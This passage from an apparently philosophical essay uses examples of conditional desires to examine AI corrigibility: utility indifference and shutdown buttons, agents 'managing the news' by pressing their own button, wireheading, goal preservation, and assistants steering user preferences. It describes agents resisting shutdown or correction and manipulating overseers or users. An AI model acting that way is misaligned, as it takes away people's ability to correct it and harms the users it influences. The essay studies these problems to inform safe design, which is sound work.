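Now suppose Derek gets his money back if he loses the desire. The ticket then costs him something only if the desire lasts, so buying it is better by 16q, and he buys it whenever q is above zero. He acts as if the desire were certain to last. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) prove a general version of this in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. An agent whose total reward is fixed whenever some event happens behaves as if it thought the event impossible. For example, an agent that gets the same amount if a coin lands heads, however it has bet, will bet on tails at any odds. But their proof assumes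 that the agent can't affect the chance of the event.

### Changing the odds

The accounts differ about what Derek does once he can affect q. The table gives the value to him of raising q from 0 to 1, which is his score if the desire lasts minus his score if it lapses.

| Account | With the ticket | Without the ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | 20 | 0 |
| Material | 0 | −20 |
| Cancelling | 10 | −10 |

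Suppose that skipping a heavy dinner would make Derek's desire ten percentage points more likely to last. Once he has the ticket, skipping dinner is worth 2 to him on the conjunctive account, 1 on the cancelling account and nothing on the material account. Without the ticket, making the desire ten points less likely to last is worth 2 to him on the material account and 1 on the cancelling account. The ordinary Derek wouldn't try to change how likely his desire is to last in either situation, so none of the three utility functions describes him in both.

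Under the cancelling account, he has a motive in both situations because 0 lies between 10 and −10. He wants a desire to last if he can satisfy it and to lapse if he can't.

Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a robot with the first of these motives. It works at the door of a concert venue, where it decides who gets a wristband showing that they are old enough to drink, and later it serves at the bar. At the bar it gains 1 for giving a drink to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for giving a drink to someone without one. At the door it loses 1 if it asks for identification. Humans also check its decisions 1% of the time, and it loses 1 if they find a mistake. Half the customers are adults, and appearances are right two times in three. The robot expects about 0.5 per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, so it gives them to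 everyone.

The robot is rewarded for serving a drink only if the customer has a wristband. If the customer doesn't have one, the robot serves nothing and scores 0, the same score Derek gets when his desire is cancelled. The robot gets the customer a wristband because it can then earn 1 by serving the drink.

### Taking the pill

For the second example, suppose Derek's desire is certain to last unless he takes a pill, which costs 1. To swim, he must pay 4 at a gate by the river at moonrise. If he takes the pill, he won't go.

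| Account | Take the pill | Pay and swim | Do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunctive | −11 | 6 | −10 |
| Material | 9 | 6 | −10 |
| Cancelling | −1 | 6 | −10 |

On the material account, Derek takes the pill, since it satisfies his desire with less disutility than a swim. On the cancelling account he swims, as we would expect of someone who wants to swim. But if the river is closed, he takes the pill even on the cancelling account, because −1 is better than the −10 he gets from doing neither. A third outcome therefore limits the incentive to shed desires to cases where satisfying the desire is impossible or has too much disutility, but doesn't remove it. On these figures, he prefers the pill once the disutility of swimming exceeds 11, compared with 1 on the material account.

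It can make sense to get rid of a craving that one can't satisfy. Someone giving up smoking would be glad of a pill that removed her craving, but she would take it because she has a further desire to be free of the craving. Derek has no such desire in the example. His motive for taking the pill comes entirely from his desire to swim and the scores we gave to frustration and cancellation.

The result depends on those scores. Someone who thinks that missing what attracts us doesn't make us worse off might score frustration as 0. The pill then gains Derek nothing when the river is closed. But a satisfied desire still scores 10 and a cancelled one 0, so when he has a ticket, he still has a motive to protect his wish to swim.

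### What a conditional desire leaves open

We scored a cancelled desire as 0, halfway between satisfied and frustrated, but McDaniel and Bradley's account doesn't require this. The preference they attribute to Derek concerns only evenings when he still wants to swim. To give him a utility function, we also had to compare those evenings with ones when he no longer does.

A different Bradley, the decision theorist Richard Bradley, has a way to value something on a condition without making that comparison. In *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory* (2006), he defines the desirability of h given f as

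V(h given f) = V(f and h) − V(f) + V(⊤),

where ⊤ is a proposition that is true in every case. He sets V(⊤) at 0, so the formula measures how much better or worse f-and-h is than f alone. The value of f alone is an average over the ways f could turn out, weighted by how likely they are given f.

Suppose again that there is a 40% chance that Derek will still want to swim, and a 75% chance that he will swim if he does. On our earlier scores, still wanting to swim is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × (−10) = 5. If he still wants to swim, swimming is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, and staying ashore is worth −10 − 5 = −15. Moving the zero point of the scale doesn't change these last two figures, because each is the difference between two values.

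Bradley values the prospect "if f, then h" at V(h given f) multiplied by the probability of f. The prospect that Derek swims if he still wants to is worth 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the prospect that he doesn't swim if he still wants to is worth 0.4 × (−15) = −6. The difference is 8 (20q with q = 0.4), so Derek also pays 4 for the ticket under this account. The theory also covers combined plans, such as swimming if he still wants to and reading if he doesn't. It multiplies the value of each possible evening by its probability and adds the results, so the plan has a value even though only half of it will apply.

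These conditional values are the same whether Derek would like his wish to last, would like to be rid of it, or doesn't care, because the formula subtracts the value of still wanting to swim. An agent that knows only these values therefore knows whether to buy a ticket but not whether to take a pill. According to *Conditional desirability*, the values are also part of the agent's present attitudes, not the ones it would acquire on learning that the condition holds. That fits Derek's case, since he already has the desire at four o'clock.

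Under the formula, V(f given f) is V(f) − V(f), or 0, so nothing has any value on the supposition that it is true. James Joyce, who defends a rival decision theory, rejects this consequence. He thinks it more plausible, and more useful for the theory, to let things we know or suppose to be true have value. Someone who takes it for granted that she has recovered from an illness can still think her recovery a very good thing. In *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, Stefánsson (2014) reports that Joyce and Richard Jeffrey both accept the thesis that a proposition is equally desirable whether or not it is true. Stefánsson argues that this thesis conflicts with how we do and should think about conditional desirability.

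If we leave out the subtraction, then given that Derek still wants the swim, swimming is worth 10 and staying ashore is worth −10. The difference is still 20, so the choice about the ticket doesn't change. The 5 measures what the swim adds given that he still wants it, whereas the 10 measures how good such an evening is overall. Derek needs the overall figure to decide about the pill, because only that figure can be compared with the value of an evening when the desire has gone.

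### Making the agent indifferent

Perhaps we can choose the scores so that Derek has no motive to change q. Suppose an option gives him an average score of K if his desire lasts and L if it lapses. His overall average is qK + (1 − q)L, so raising q from 0 to 1 increases it by K − L. He is indifferent to q only if K = L.

This must hold for every option. Leaving aside the price, which Derek pays either way, K is 10 with the ticket and −10 without it. L must therefore take the same two values, so a lapsed desire cannot have a fixed score. It must be given the value that Derek would have had if the desire had lasted.

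The content "if I still wanted to swim, I would swim" supplies this value. The conditional is true if he has the ticket, even if he loses the desire, and false if he doesn't have the ticket. If the river is closed, the pill doesn't help him, because he wouldn't have swum even if he had still wanted to. He scores −11 with the pill and −10 without it.

However, an avoidable cost can give Derek a motive to take the pill. Suppose the river is open and swimming costs 4 at the gate. If he takes the pill, the conditional is true, because he would have paid and swum if he had still wanted to. He therefore gets credit for the swim without paying for it and scores 10 − 1 = 9, compared with 10 − 4 = 6 for paying and swimming. To remove this motive, a lapsed desire must count for the value he would have had after subtracting the gate fee. That is 10 − 4 = 6, so taking the pill gives him only 6 − 1 =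 5, and he swims.

Indifference also has the drawback that an agent with the "would" content buys the ticket even if q is zero, since 6 is better than −10. This is like Bea filling her fridge with beer when she knows she will no longer want beer by the evening. The feature that made this content a poor account of when her desire is fulfilled also makes the agent spend money on desires it expects to lose.

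Caring about what would have happened need not be irrational. *Counterfactual desirability* extends Jeffrey's decision theory to cover such preferences, and shows that an agent with them can still be maximising desirability. They can also be useful, as in the case of the robot at the concert. One of Armstrong and O'Rourke's remedies is to reward the robot for serving people who would have had a wristband if it had always checked identification. The robot can't change who those people are, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. But the wristband itself no longer controls the reward, and Armstrong and O'Rourke note that this remedy is unsuitable when humans want to use the actual event to control the agent.

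### Utility indifference and the off switch

A closely related problem arises in AI safety research. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) ask how to design an agent that lets people correct it. They take the simple case of an agent with a shutdown button, a normal utility function, N, and a second one, S, that rewards shutting down. The agent should follow S if someone presses the button and N otherwise, without trying to cause or prevent the press. Any machines or programs it builds should obey the button too.

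If shutting down scores too little, the agent will pay to stop people from pressing the button, and if it scores too much, the agent will pay to make them press it. The cancelling account has the same problem with its score of 0. Stuart Armstrong's answer, utility indifference, is to compensate the agent. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, an agent that has taken action a gets

- N, if nobody presses the button
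- S + f(a), if somebody does,

where f(a) = E[N given no press, after a] − E[S given a press, after a], and E is the average the agent expects. The first term in f(a) gives the agent what it would have expected without a press. The second takes away what it expects to gain from shutting down.

The expected value after a press is then

E[S given a press, after a] + f(a) = E[N given no press, after a].

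This is also the expected value without a press, so the agent won't give up anything to change the chance of a press. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent can no longer affect f(a), so it acts according to S.

Losing a desire is like a press of the button, since a different set of preferences takes over. Armstrong and O'Rourke give a version for a change from reward R to reward R′. When the change happens, the agent receives a one-off extra reward equal to the best it could have expected under R, minus what it expects under R′. It acts as a perfect R-maximiser before the change and a perfect R′-maximiser afterwards. The arrangement isn't stable, though, because the agent would lose nothing on average by deleting the extra reward.

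#### Where indifference fails

Soares and colleagues prove that their agent chooses its first action as if nobody will ever press the button. Derek, choosing the same way, would buy the ticket if there were any chance that his desire would last.

They also find that the agent won't go to any trouble to make sure that shutdown works. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. It could make the machinery stop safely when somebody presses the button, but it won't delay its project even slightly to do so. Runaway machinery may score as a disaster under S, but the compensation rises to cover the loss. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) lists ensuring that shutdown works as the requirement that the 2015 designs demonstrably fail. *Human Control* (2023) sets out conditions under which utility indifference does work, including that the agent must still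 be able to obey at the later stage, however it behaved earlier.

Another fault is that the agent has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation makes the value after a press 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5.

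Derek could do the same with the weather. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a storm, he swims if the night is calm, and the pill is free. If he does nothing, his average score is 0. If he arranges to take the pill whenever it storms, he keeps his desire only on calm nights, so his score given that the desire lasts is 10. Under utility indifference, he also gets 10 on stormy nights.

This plan doesn't work under the "would" content. On a stormy night he wouldn't have swum even if he had still wanted to, so the pill leaves him with −10. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning like this might remove the incentive to manage the news, but they don't work out the idea. They think the agent's neglect of its shutdown behaviour is harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

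The choice of compensation can also affect whether the agent avoids states where somebody could press the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that gives the agent the value it would expect once it has reached such a state. The agent may still avoid these states if they are worse for it than the alternatives. The paper suggests instead using the value the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is closer to the formula above.

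Researchers disagree about how indifferent an agent should be. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formulation, the agent must not try to prevent or cause the pressing of its shutdown button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the ban on causing it, since it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. Similarly, we might want an agent to try to get rid of a harmful desire rather than be indifferent to losing it.

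### Present or future utilities?

So far Derek has judged the evening by the utility function he has in the afternoon. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares this with other ways an agent can evaluate changes to itself. In one example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and gets rewards for winning. It discovers that, because of a bug, it can type a command that changes its utility function to one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on which utility function it uses to judge the future and whether it foresees how the change will affect its actions.

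| Kind of agent | Judges the future by | Expects its later actions to follow | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Its future utility function | Its present or its future policy | Seeks changes that raise its scores |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | Its future policy | Avoids changes that lower its present score |

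Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent does best by its own standard if it adopts a utility function that gives everything the maximum score. An ignorant agent may change itself by accident, because it doesn't realise that the change will affect how it acts. A realistic chess agent keeps its utility function, because it foresees that it would stop trying to win if every outcome got the maximum score.

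Suppose a pill would make Derek delighted with whatever happens tonight. A hedonistic Derek takes it, even if he could have swum for free. An ignorant Derek sees no reason to refuse it, because he assumes he will go to the river anyway. A realistic Derek whose desire has the content "I swim" refuses, because he knows he would stay at home if he took it. The next section discusses the general argument that agents will protect their goals in this way.

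Still, a realistic agent doesn't always protect its desires. Everitt and colleagues assume that the utility function doesn't depend on whether the agent has modified itself. A persistence-conditional desire breaks this assumption, because its score depends on whether the agent still has it. When the river was closed and Derek took the pill, he was realistic in their sense. He foresaw exactly what the pill would do and judged the result by his afternoon utility function, which scored a cancelled desire above a frustrated one.

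Everitt and colleagues recognise a drawback of realistic agents, which is that they will resist their designers' attempts to correct a mistaken utility function. A realistic agent that is supposed to learn better values over time will also want to turn itself into one that no longer learns. An agent whose desire is conditional on that desire persisting seems more flexible, but whether it accepts a change depends on how it scores the loss of that desire.

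### Giving several selves a vote

Everitt and colleagues' agents use either their present utility function or their future one. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes that people whose values may change should combine the two. In one of his examples, Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension now and receive a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the trip today but probably won't at ninety. In another, Fernando can make a binding promise to give part of his pension to charity, but he expects that by the time he retires he will want his children to have the money.

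On Pettigrew's view, an agent should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves, and choose the option with the highest expected value by that average. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he compares a person to a collective made up of selves with different values.

Averaging doesn't settle whether a desire is conditional on its own persistence. Suppose Derek is certain to lose his wish to swim, his evening self will score 0 whether or not he swims, and he gives his afternoon and evening selves equal weight. If his afternoon desire to swim is unconditional, the ticket raises the average from −5 to 5, so he pays 4 for a swim he won't want. If the desire is conditional on its own persistence and he scores a cancelled desire as 0, his afternoon self also scores 0 either way, so he keeps his money. Erik's choice also depends on whether his desire is conditional.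 If he wants the theme park only on the condition that he will still enjoy such things at ninety, his present desire gives him little reason to pay.

Averaging doesn't remove the motive to shed desires either. Suppose the river is closed and Derek's desire to swim is unconditional. If he keeps the desire, both selves score −10. If he takes the pill, his afternoon self still scores −10 but his evening self scores 0, so the average is −5, or −6 after paying for the pill. He therefore takes the pill, and would do so unless his afternoon self had at least 90% of the weight.

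The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Pettigrew's proposal to AI systems and finds a stronger form of this motive. He imagines an agent that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. It can either make 500 more, or switch to a utility function that values staples at 10 each and make 500 staples. By its present utility function, keeping its goal is worth 1,000 and switching is worth 500, so it refuses to switch. If it gives equal weight to its present and future utility functions, keeping its goal is still worth 1,000, but switching is worth 2,750, the average of 500 and 5,000, so it switches.

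Goldstein thinks this shows how an agent could let people change its goals. But the agent switches because the new utility function assigns higher numbers, and it would switch even more readily to one that valued staples at 100 each. It also has an incentive to manipulate people into giving it such a function. As in the case of the woman deciding whether to marry, the comparison assumes that a point means the same on both scales.

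Pettigrew proposes that people give more weight to selves whose values are closer to their present ones. Goldstein adapts this to make the agent indifferent to the switch. With staples worth 10 each, the agent is indifferent if its present utility function has about 89% of the weight, since 0.89 × 500 + 0.11 × 5,000 is roughly 1,000. With staples worth 100 each, the present function needs about 99%. The weights now have to change with each new goal, much as the compensation f(a) changed with each action. Goldstein also suggests counting future utility functions only when the agent can adopt them with little effort. It would be easy to accept a change that people offer and usually hard to manipulate them, though he admits that this rule could still allow small, easy acts of manipulation.

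Goldstein gives no weight to the agent's past utility functions, because otherwise there would be a limit to how far people could change its goals. Pettigrew takes past preferences more seriously. In one of his cases, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician but now wants only to study physics. When friends ask her to join their band, her old ambition needs to be given weight only if, like the young Parfit's wish to be a poet, it wasn't conditional on her continuing to have it.

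## Value drift in present artificial systems

The idealised Derek knows exactly how each evening scores and how each action will affect his wishes. The best-known AI systems today are language models, which learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text, and nobody writes a utility function into them. But what a model is disposed to pursue can change when developers train it further after it can already hold a conversation, or when people use it for long stretches at a time. According to a well-known argument, a capable enough system would try to prevent such changes, whatever its goals were.

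### Why an agent would protect its goals

In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would share certain drives, including one to preserve their goals. *Instrumental succession* explains that by "drive" he meant a tendency, not a felt urge. Nick Bostrom restated the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate goals are useful for achieving almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). The draft paper *Instrumental Convergence?* puts their conclusion in terms of desire: even if we know nothing about what an AI called Sia ultimately wants, we should expect her to want to preserve her own desires.

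The argument has three steps:

1. An agent chooses what it expects will best achieve its present goal.
2. It is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal later.
3. So, other things being equal, it chooses to keep its goal.

*Institutional AI* (2026) gives the second step as the reason to expect agents to preserve their goals. *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a stronger version, in which an agent like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent will never choose to change its utility function.

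An agent can sometimes have reason to change its own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that an agent may have many final goals, so we also need to know how it balances them when they conflict. Still, an agent that wants only paperclips would usually make fewer of them if it stopped wanting them.

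The argument assumes, however, that the present goal remains the standard for times when the agent no longer has it. This assumption held for the young Parfit's wish to be a poet, so he had a reason to avoid anything that might weaken it. Derek is also more likely to swim at moonrise if he still wants to, but if he no longer wants to by then, he doesn't fall short by not swimming. The lower chance that he would swim therefore gives him no reason to preserve the wish.

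### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, object to the argument whatever kind of goal is involved. They distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The instrumental convergence thesis concerns only means-rationality, since it is supposed to hold whatever an agent's ends are. They argue that abandoning a goal doesn't violate means-rationality, because an agent can take every necessary means to the goal while it has it, and no longer needs to take any means to it after giving it up.

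Readers debated the argument with Southan in a LessWrong thread on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. One example was Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. A commenter argued that on Monday she should keep the goal, because she fails to eat offered cake once if she drops it and never if she keeps it. Southan replied that she has zero failures either way, because "She fails by 'the goal' but never fails by 'her goal.'"

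The obvious reply, which the paper calls the delay objection, is that the mistake happens on Monday. A critic in the thread develops it with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish. The critic argues that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, since she still wants the wall painted and is rejecting a step she needs to take to finish it.

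Southan, Ward and Semler accept that it would normally be irrational for Marian to deprive herself on the first day of something she needs on the second. For example, if she threw away her brushes, she would still want to paint the next morning but be unable to. But they make an exception for the goal itself, because if she loses the goal, she never both has it and has failed to achieve it. The critic answers that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means, not about avoiding failure, and that keeping the goal is one of those means.

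Part of this dispute is about how to state the requirement to take the means to one's ends. On the narrow-scope reading, if Marian has the goal, she is required to take the means. On the wide-scope reading, she is required either to take the means or not to have the goal. The wide-scope requirement has the form of a material conditional, so dropping the goal is enough to meet it. But even on this reading, Marian seems to break the requirement on the first day, when she has the goal and does not press the button.

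Other commenters thought the argument applied only to extremely short-sighted agents. Suppose two actions would each make ten paperclips now, but one would also turn the agent into one that makes cakes instead. An agent that counts only the next ten paperclips has no reason to prefer either action. An agent that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the action that would change its goal, and looking just two steps ahead is usually enough to see why. Southan answered that short-sightedness is irrelevant, because an agent can look far ahead and take into account that it will no longer have the goal.

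He claims only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid AI systems from dropping their goals. He doesn't predict that they will, and he agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. A system might still preserve its goals for some other reason, such as the way its designers built it.

### Has an agent that drops a goal failed?

Marian's example divides into the same four cases as Derek's. Her goal here is for the wall to be blue by the second evening, so it could still be met if a neighbour painted the wall after she had lost interest.

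| | Kept and got | Kept and not got | Lapsed and got | Lapsed and not got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her goal, if it is unconditional | Satisfied | Frustrated | Satisfied | Frustrated |
| Her goal, if it is conditional on its own persistence | Satisfied | Frustrated | Cancelled | Cancelled |
| Does she fail at a goal she has at the time? | No | Yes | No | No |

Suppose Marian loses the goal and the wall stays white. If the goal was unconditional, she has failed by its standard, even though she no longer has it. If it was conditional on its own persistence, she has neither failed nor succeeded by its standard. Southan's phrase "her goal" corresponds to the bottom row, where he is right that she doesn't fail. But that is a fact about Marian on the second evening, and it doesn't settle what her goal required. Farokhi Kakesh similarly held that Jane's childhood wish to be an actress could be frustrated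 without Jane being frustrated.

The bottom row also has the same pattern as the material conditional. An agent that aimed only to avoid failing at goals while it had them would do well to drop any goal that became difficult, just as Derek, on the material account, did well to take the pill. Southan, Ward and Semler don't attribute this aim to anyone. An agent with an unconditional goal wouldn't have this aim. It would press the button on the first day because it would judge the second day by whether the wall was blue.

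Much therefore depends on which kind of goal an AI system has. One commenter in the LessWrong thread expects AI systems to care about their goals as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder, so that they also wouldn't want to become systems with different goals. He contrasts agents that judge each future moment by the values they have now, like the realistic agents Everitt and colleagues describe, with agents that judge it by the values they will have then, like their hedonistic agents. He thinks the first kind is more likely, because people are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building useful systems that aren't. Southan found this plausible, but noted that it relies on the kind of assumptions about AI systems that the instrumental convergence thesis was meant to avoid.

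An agent with a persistence-conditional goal judges a future moment by its present values if it still has them then, and gives the moment a fixed score, c, if it doesn't. Suppose an agent expects to make 500 more paperclips if it keeps its goal and 100 if it loses it. If the goal is unconditional, the agent keeps it because 500 is more than 100. If the goal is conditional on its own persistence, the agent keeps it only if 500 is more than c. The original argument therefore fails, since the 100 is now irrelevant. But if c is 0, the agent has an even stronger motive to protect its goal than before, and utility indifference is meant to remove this kind of motive.

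*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) starts from the observation that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve it. It proposes another way to modify a goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept changes to the goal and pass this feature on to any agents it creates. In experiments in simple grid-like environments, agents with standard training resisted shutdown, while agents trained with the modified goals headed straight for their target but accepted requests to stop.

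### What further training does to a model's values

Whether a language model has goals in this sense is disputed, but researchers can measure which values its answers express and whether these change. Developers usually teach a model to converse through two stages of training, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good responses to a large set of instructions. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of responses to favour the kind people preferred.

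Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked models through both stages in *Value Drifts*. They started with four models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. All were small by current standards, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). At regular points in training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers per question. Another model, GPT-4o, estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or be neutral about the topic. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and agreed with GPT-4o's judgments 92% of the time.

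Supervised fine-tuning changed the answers quickly, and the values the model acquired depended on what it was trained to imitate. When the smaller Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations, its average probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with most of the change in the first 9% of training. When the researchers instead used Alpaca, an artificial set of instructions, neutrality hardly changed, and the probability of a supportive stance rose by 0.15.

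Preference optimisation usually changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues tried three common methods on a standard dataset and measured how much support shifted on three topics. The increases ranged from 0.01 to 0.27, with both extremes on climate change. They conclude that this stage rarely realigns a model's values, although the largest shift is bigger than the one Alpaca produced on immigration.

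The researchers attribute the smaller shifts to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses express almost the same values, so training on them does little to change the model's values. When they made a dataset in which the two responses clearly differed in values, preference optimisation did change the models' values, by amounts that depended on the method. The models' earlier stability was therefore due to a weak training signal, not resistance to change.

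A model's training history can affect how stable its values are later. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models that reached the same final preferences in different ways. After the first stage of training, some had a clear political preference and others were neutral. The researchers measured how often each model's preference flipped under five interventions. Three act while the model is answering, and two change its weights, for instance by fine-tuning it further on the majority answers of the opposing group. Under the first three, models that began with a clear preference generally flipped less often than those that began neutral, even when their final preferences were the same. Under the two that change the weights, stability depended on whether later training had altered the first-stage preference.

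This makes it harder to say what it takes for a model to still have a value. In Derek's case, we could treat persistence as a matter of whether he still wants to swim, and the closest equivalent we have for a model is its answers. But two models can give the same answers today and differ in how easily they would stop giving them, so we can learn little from a model's answers about how firmly it holds the preference they express.

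### What long use does

A model's behaviour can also drift while its weights stay the same, because its answers depend on the whole conversation so far. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) gave models a goal and let them act on their own over more than 100,000 tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. The researchers measured how far each agent strayed when it met competing goals or had spent time pursuing another goal as a means to an end. All the agents drifted more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when they were under pressure to change course, though some kept to their goals much better than others. Evidence suggested that the drift came partly from agents increasingly copying patterns in the earlier text.

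Newer agents seem to do better on a direct test of goal drift. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) placed recent models in a stock-trading simulation and asked them to maximise a hedge fund's profits. They largely kept to this goal even under pressure. But when the researchers started them off with the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its behaviour. Models that were better in general at ranking instructions by authority were not reliably better at resisting drift.

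Values that a user sets by prompt can fade too. In one experiment, *VALUEFLOW* (2026) instructed two models in the first turn to express either strong benevolence or its opposite, then asked 100 questions from a values questionnaire without repeating the instruction. The researchers ran each version 50 times. Answers drifted towards neutrality in both cases, slightly faster when the models were told to express the opposite of benevolence.

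The agent that follows a weaker agent's record may never have had the hedge fund's goal, so these may not be cases of lapsed desire. It received an instruction and a long example of another agent ignoring it. The text it was responding to changed, and a fresh conversation would restore the original behaviour. Derek, by contrast, can't restart the evening to recover the wish to swim that he lost after a heavy dinner.

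### Whether models want to keep their values

*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to measuring whether a model wants to keep its values, as distinct from whether it keeps them. It estimates how much a model values different outcomes, including changes to its own preferences. When a model prefers one outcome to another, the researchers describe a future in which that preference has reversed and estimate the utility the model assigns to that future. They repeat this for reversals of different severity, and the correlation between severity and utility gives what they call a corrigibility score. Scores fell as models got larger, so larger models were less inclined to accept substantial changes to their future values. The researchers add that this doesn't show that present models actively resist such changes. Models have advanced a great deal since the paper appeared in early 2025.

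Even taken at face value, a low score doesn't tell us whether a model's preferences are conditional on their own persistence. A model might dislike a reversal for any of these reasons:

- It has an unconditional preference, and expects its later self to bring about the worse outcome.
- It has a persistence-conditional preference that it expects to satisfy, and would rather satisfy it than have it cancelled.
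- It has a separate preference for staying as it is, like someone who wants to go on wanting to run.

A slightly different comparison, which isn't from the literature, would help to separate them. The model would be asked to compare two futures in which it has lost its preference, differing only in whether the thing it used to prefer happens (lapsed and got, or lapsed and not got). A model with an unconditional preference should rate the future where it happens higher. A model whose preference is conditional on its own persistence should be indifferent, as Derek is to a swim he won't want. The model's attitude to losing the preference can't affect the result, because it loses the preference in both futures.

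A model that says it wants things to turn out well after it is gone may not be disposed to do anything about it. Models learn from text by people, who often say this, and a model could simply be reproducing it. To find out what a model is disposed to do, researchers would have to give it chances to act on the preference and see which it took. The training studies have a related weakness. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that training on WildChat made models more neutral because the dataset consists of conversations with GPT-3.5, which tended to refuse to take sides. But a model that has learned to avoid a question may still hold the opinion it used to express.

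If some artificial systems had desires, what retraining does to those desires would also matter for the systems' own sake. *Desire-fulfilment and consciousness* (2025) argues that, if getting what one desires is good for one, some individuals with no capacity for consciousness can have lives that go well or badly. Suppose such a system wants a forest to survive, and its developers retrain it so that it no longer cares. If the desire was conditional on its own persistence, retraining cancels it, and the system loses nothing when the forest burns down. If the desire was unconditional, the fire frustrates it, and whether that is bad for the system depends on which rule for lapsed desires is correct. Retraining itself frustrates a desire only if the system wanted to go on caring about forests. Retraining could still be bad for the system by depriving it of satisfactions it would otherwise have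 had.

### When the user's preferences change

In practice, the preferences that change during a conversation are often the user's. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, for the sake of her health. Later she tells it to forget this and order fast food. An assistant that aims to satisfy her has to decide whether to follow her earlier preference or her later one. It may also be able to influence her preferences, for example by soothing her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.

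Their formal model extends a standard one, the Markov decision process, in which an agent repeatedly chooses an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a reward. They add the user's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the user rates what happens. The model has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, s
- a set of cognitive states, θ
- a set of actions, a
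- the probability of each next pair (s′, θ′), given the present s and θ and the action a
- for each θ, a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), which states how a user in that cognitive state rates the step from s to s′

The assistant's action can therefore change both the world and the standard by which the user judges it. A policy (a rule for choosing actions) is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total reward when R_θ is used to evaluate every step. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the user could reach.

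Bob's case is ambiguous because his rating of conspiracy theories depends on whether he already believes them. The assistant can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. He rates being shown this material at −100 at first, but at 100 once he is a believer. If the assistant adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 0 after two showings and 100 after three, so over three or more rounds it gets the highest total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues think that systems that recommend content to maximise clicks over time come close to this.

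Judging everything by the user's initial preferences avoids that result if Bob starts out in his natural state. But if he starts as a believer, the assistant keeps him a believer and draws him back whenever he wavers. In an example based on Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he will hate being one. The assistant pushes him to become a poet because his initial preferences rate that life highly, and it keeps him in that life even though he now rates each step at −10.

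Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria for what the assistant should aim at.

| Criterion | Whose ratings count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Favours making the user easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The user's at the end | Ignores what the user wanted before being influenced |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Can lock in early preferences or leave the user miserable |
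| Natural shifts | Those the user would have had without the assistant | Can't value improvements the assistant makes possible |
| Constrained real-time | The user's at each moment, with influence ruled out | Often permits little more than doing nothing |
| Myopic | The user's now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour influence, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged | Those of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
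| ParetoUD | Those of every state the user could reach | Often permits only doing nothing |

The last criterion, their own proposal, selects the best policy among those the user would rate at least as highly as doing nothing in every cognitive state the user could reach. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies. They conclude that each criterion either leads to some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

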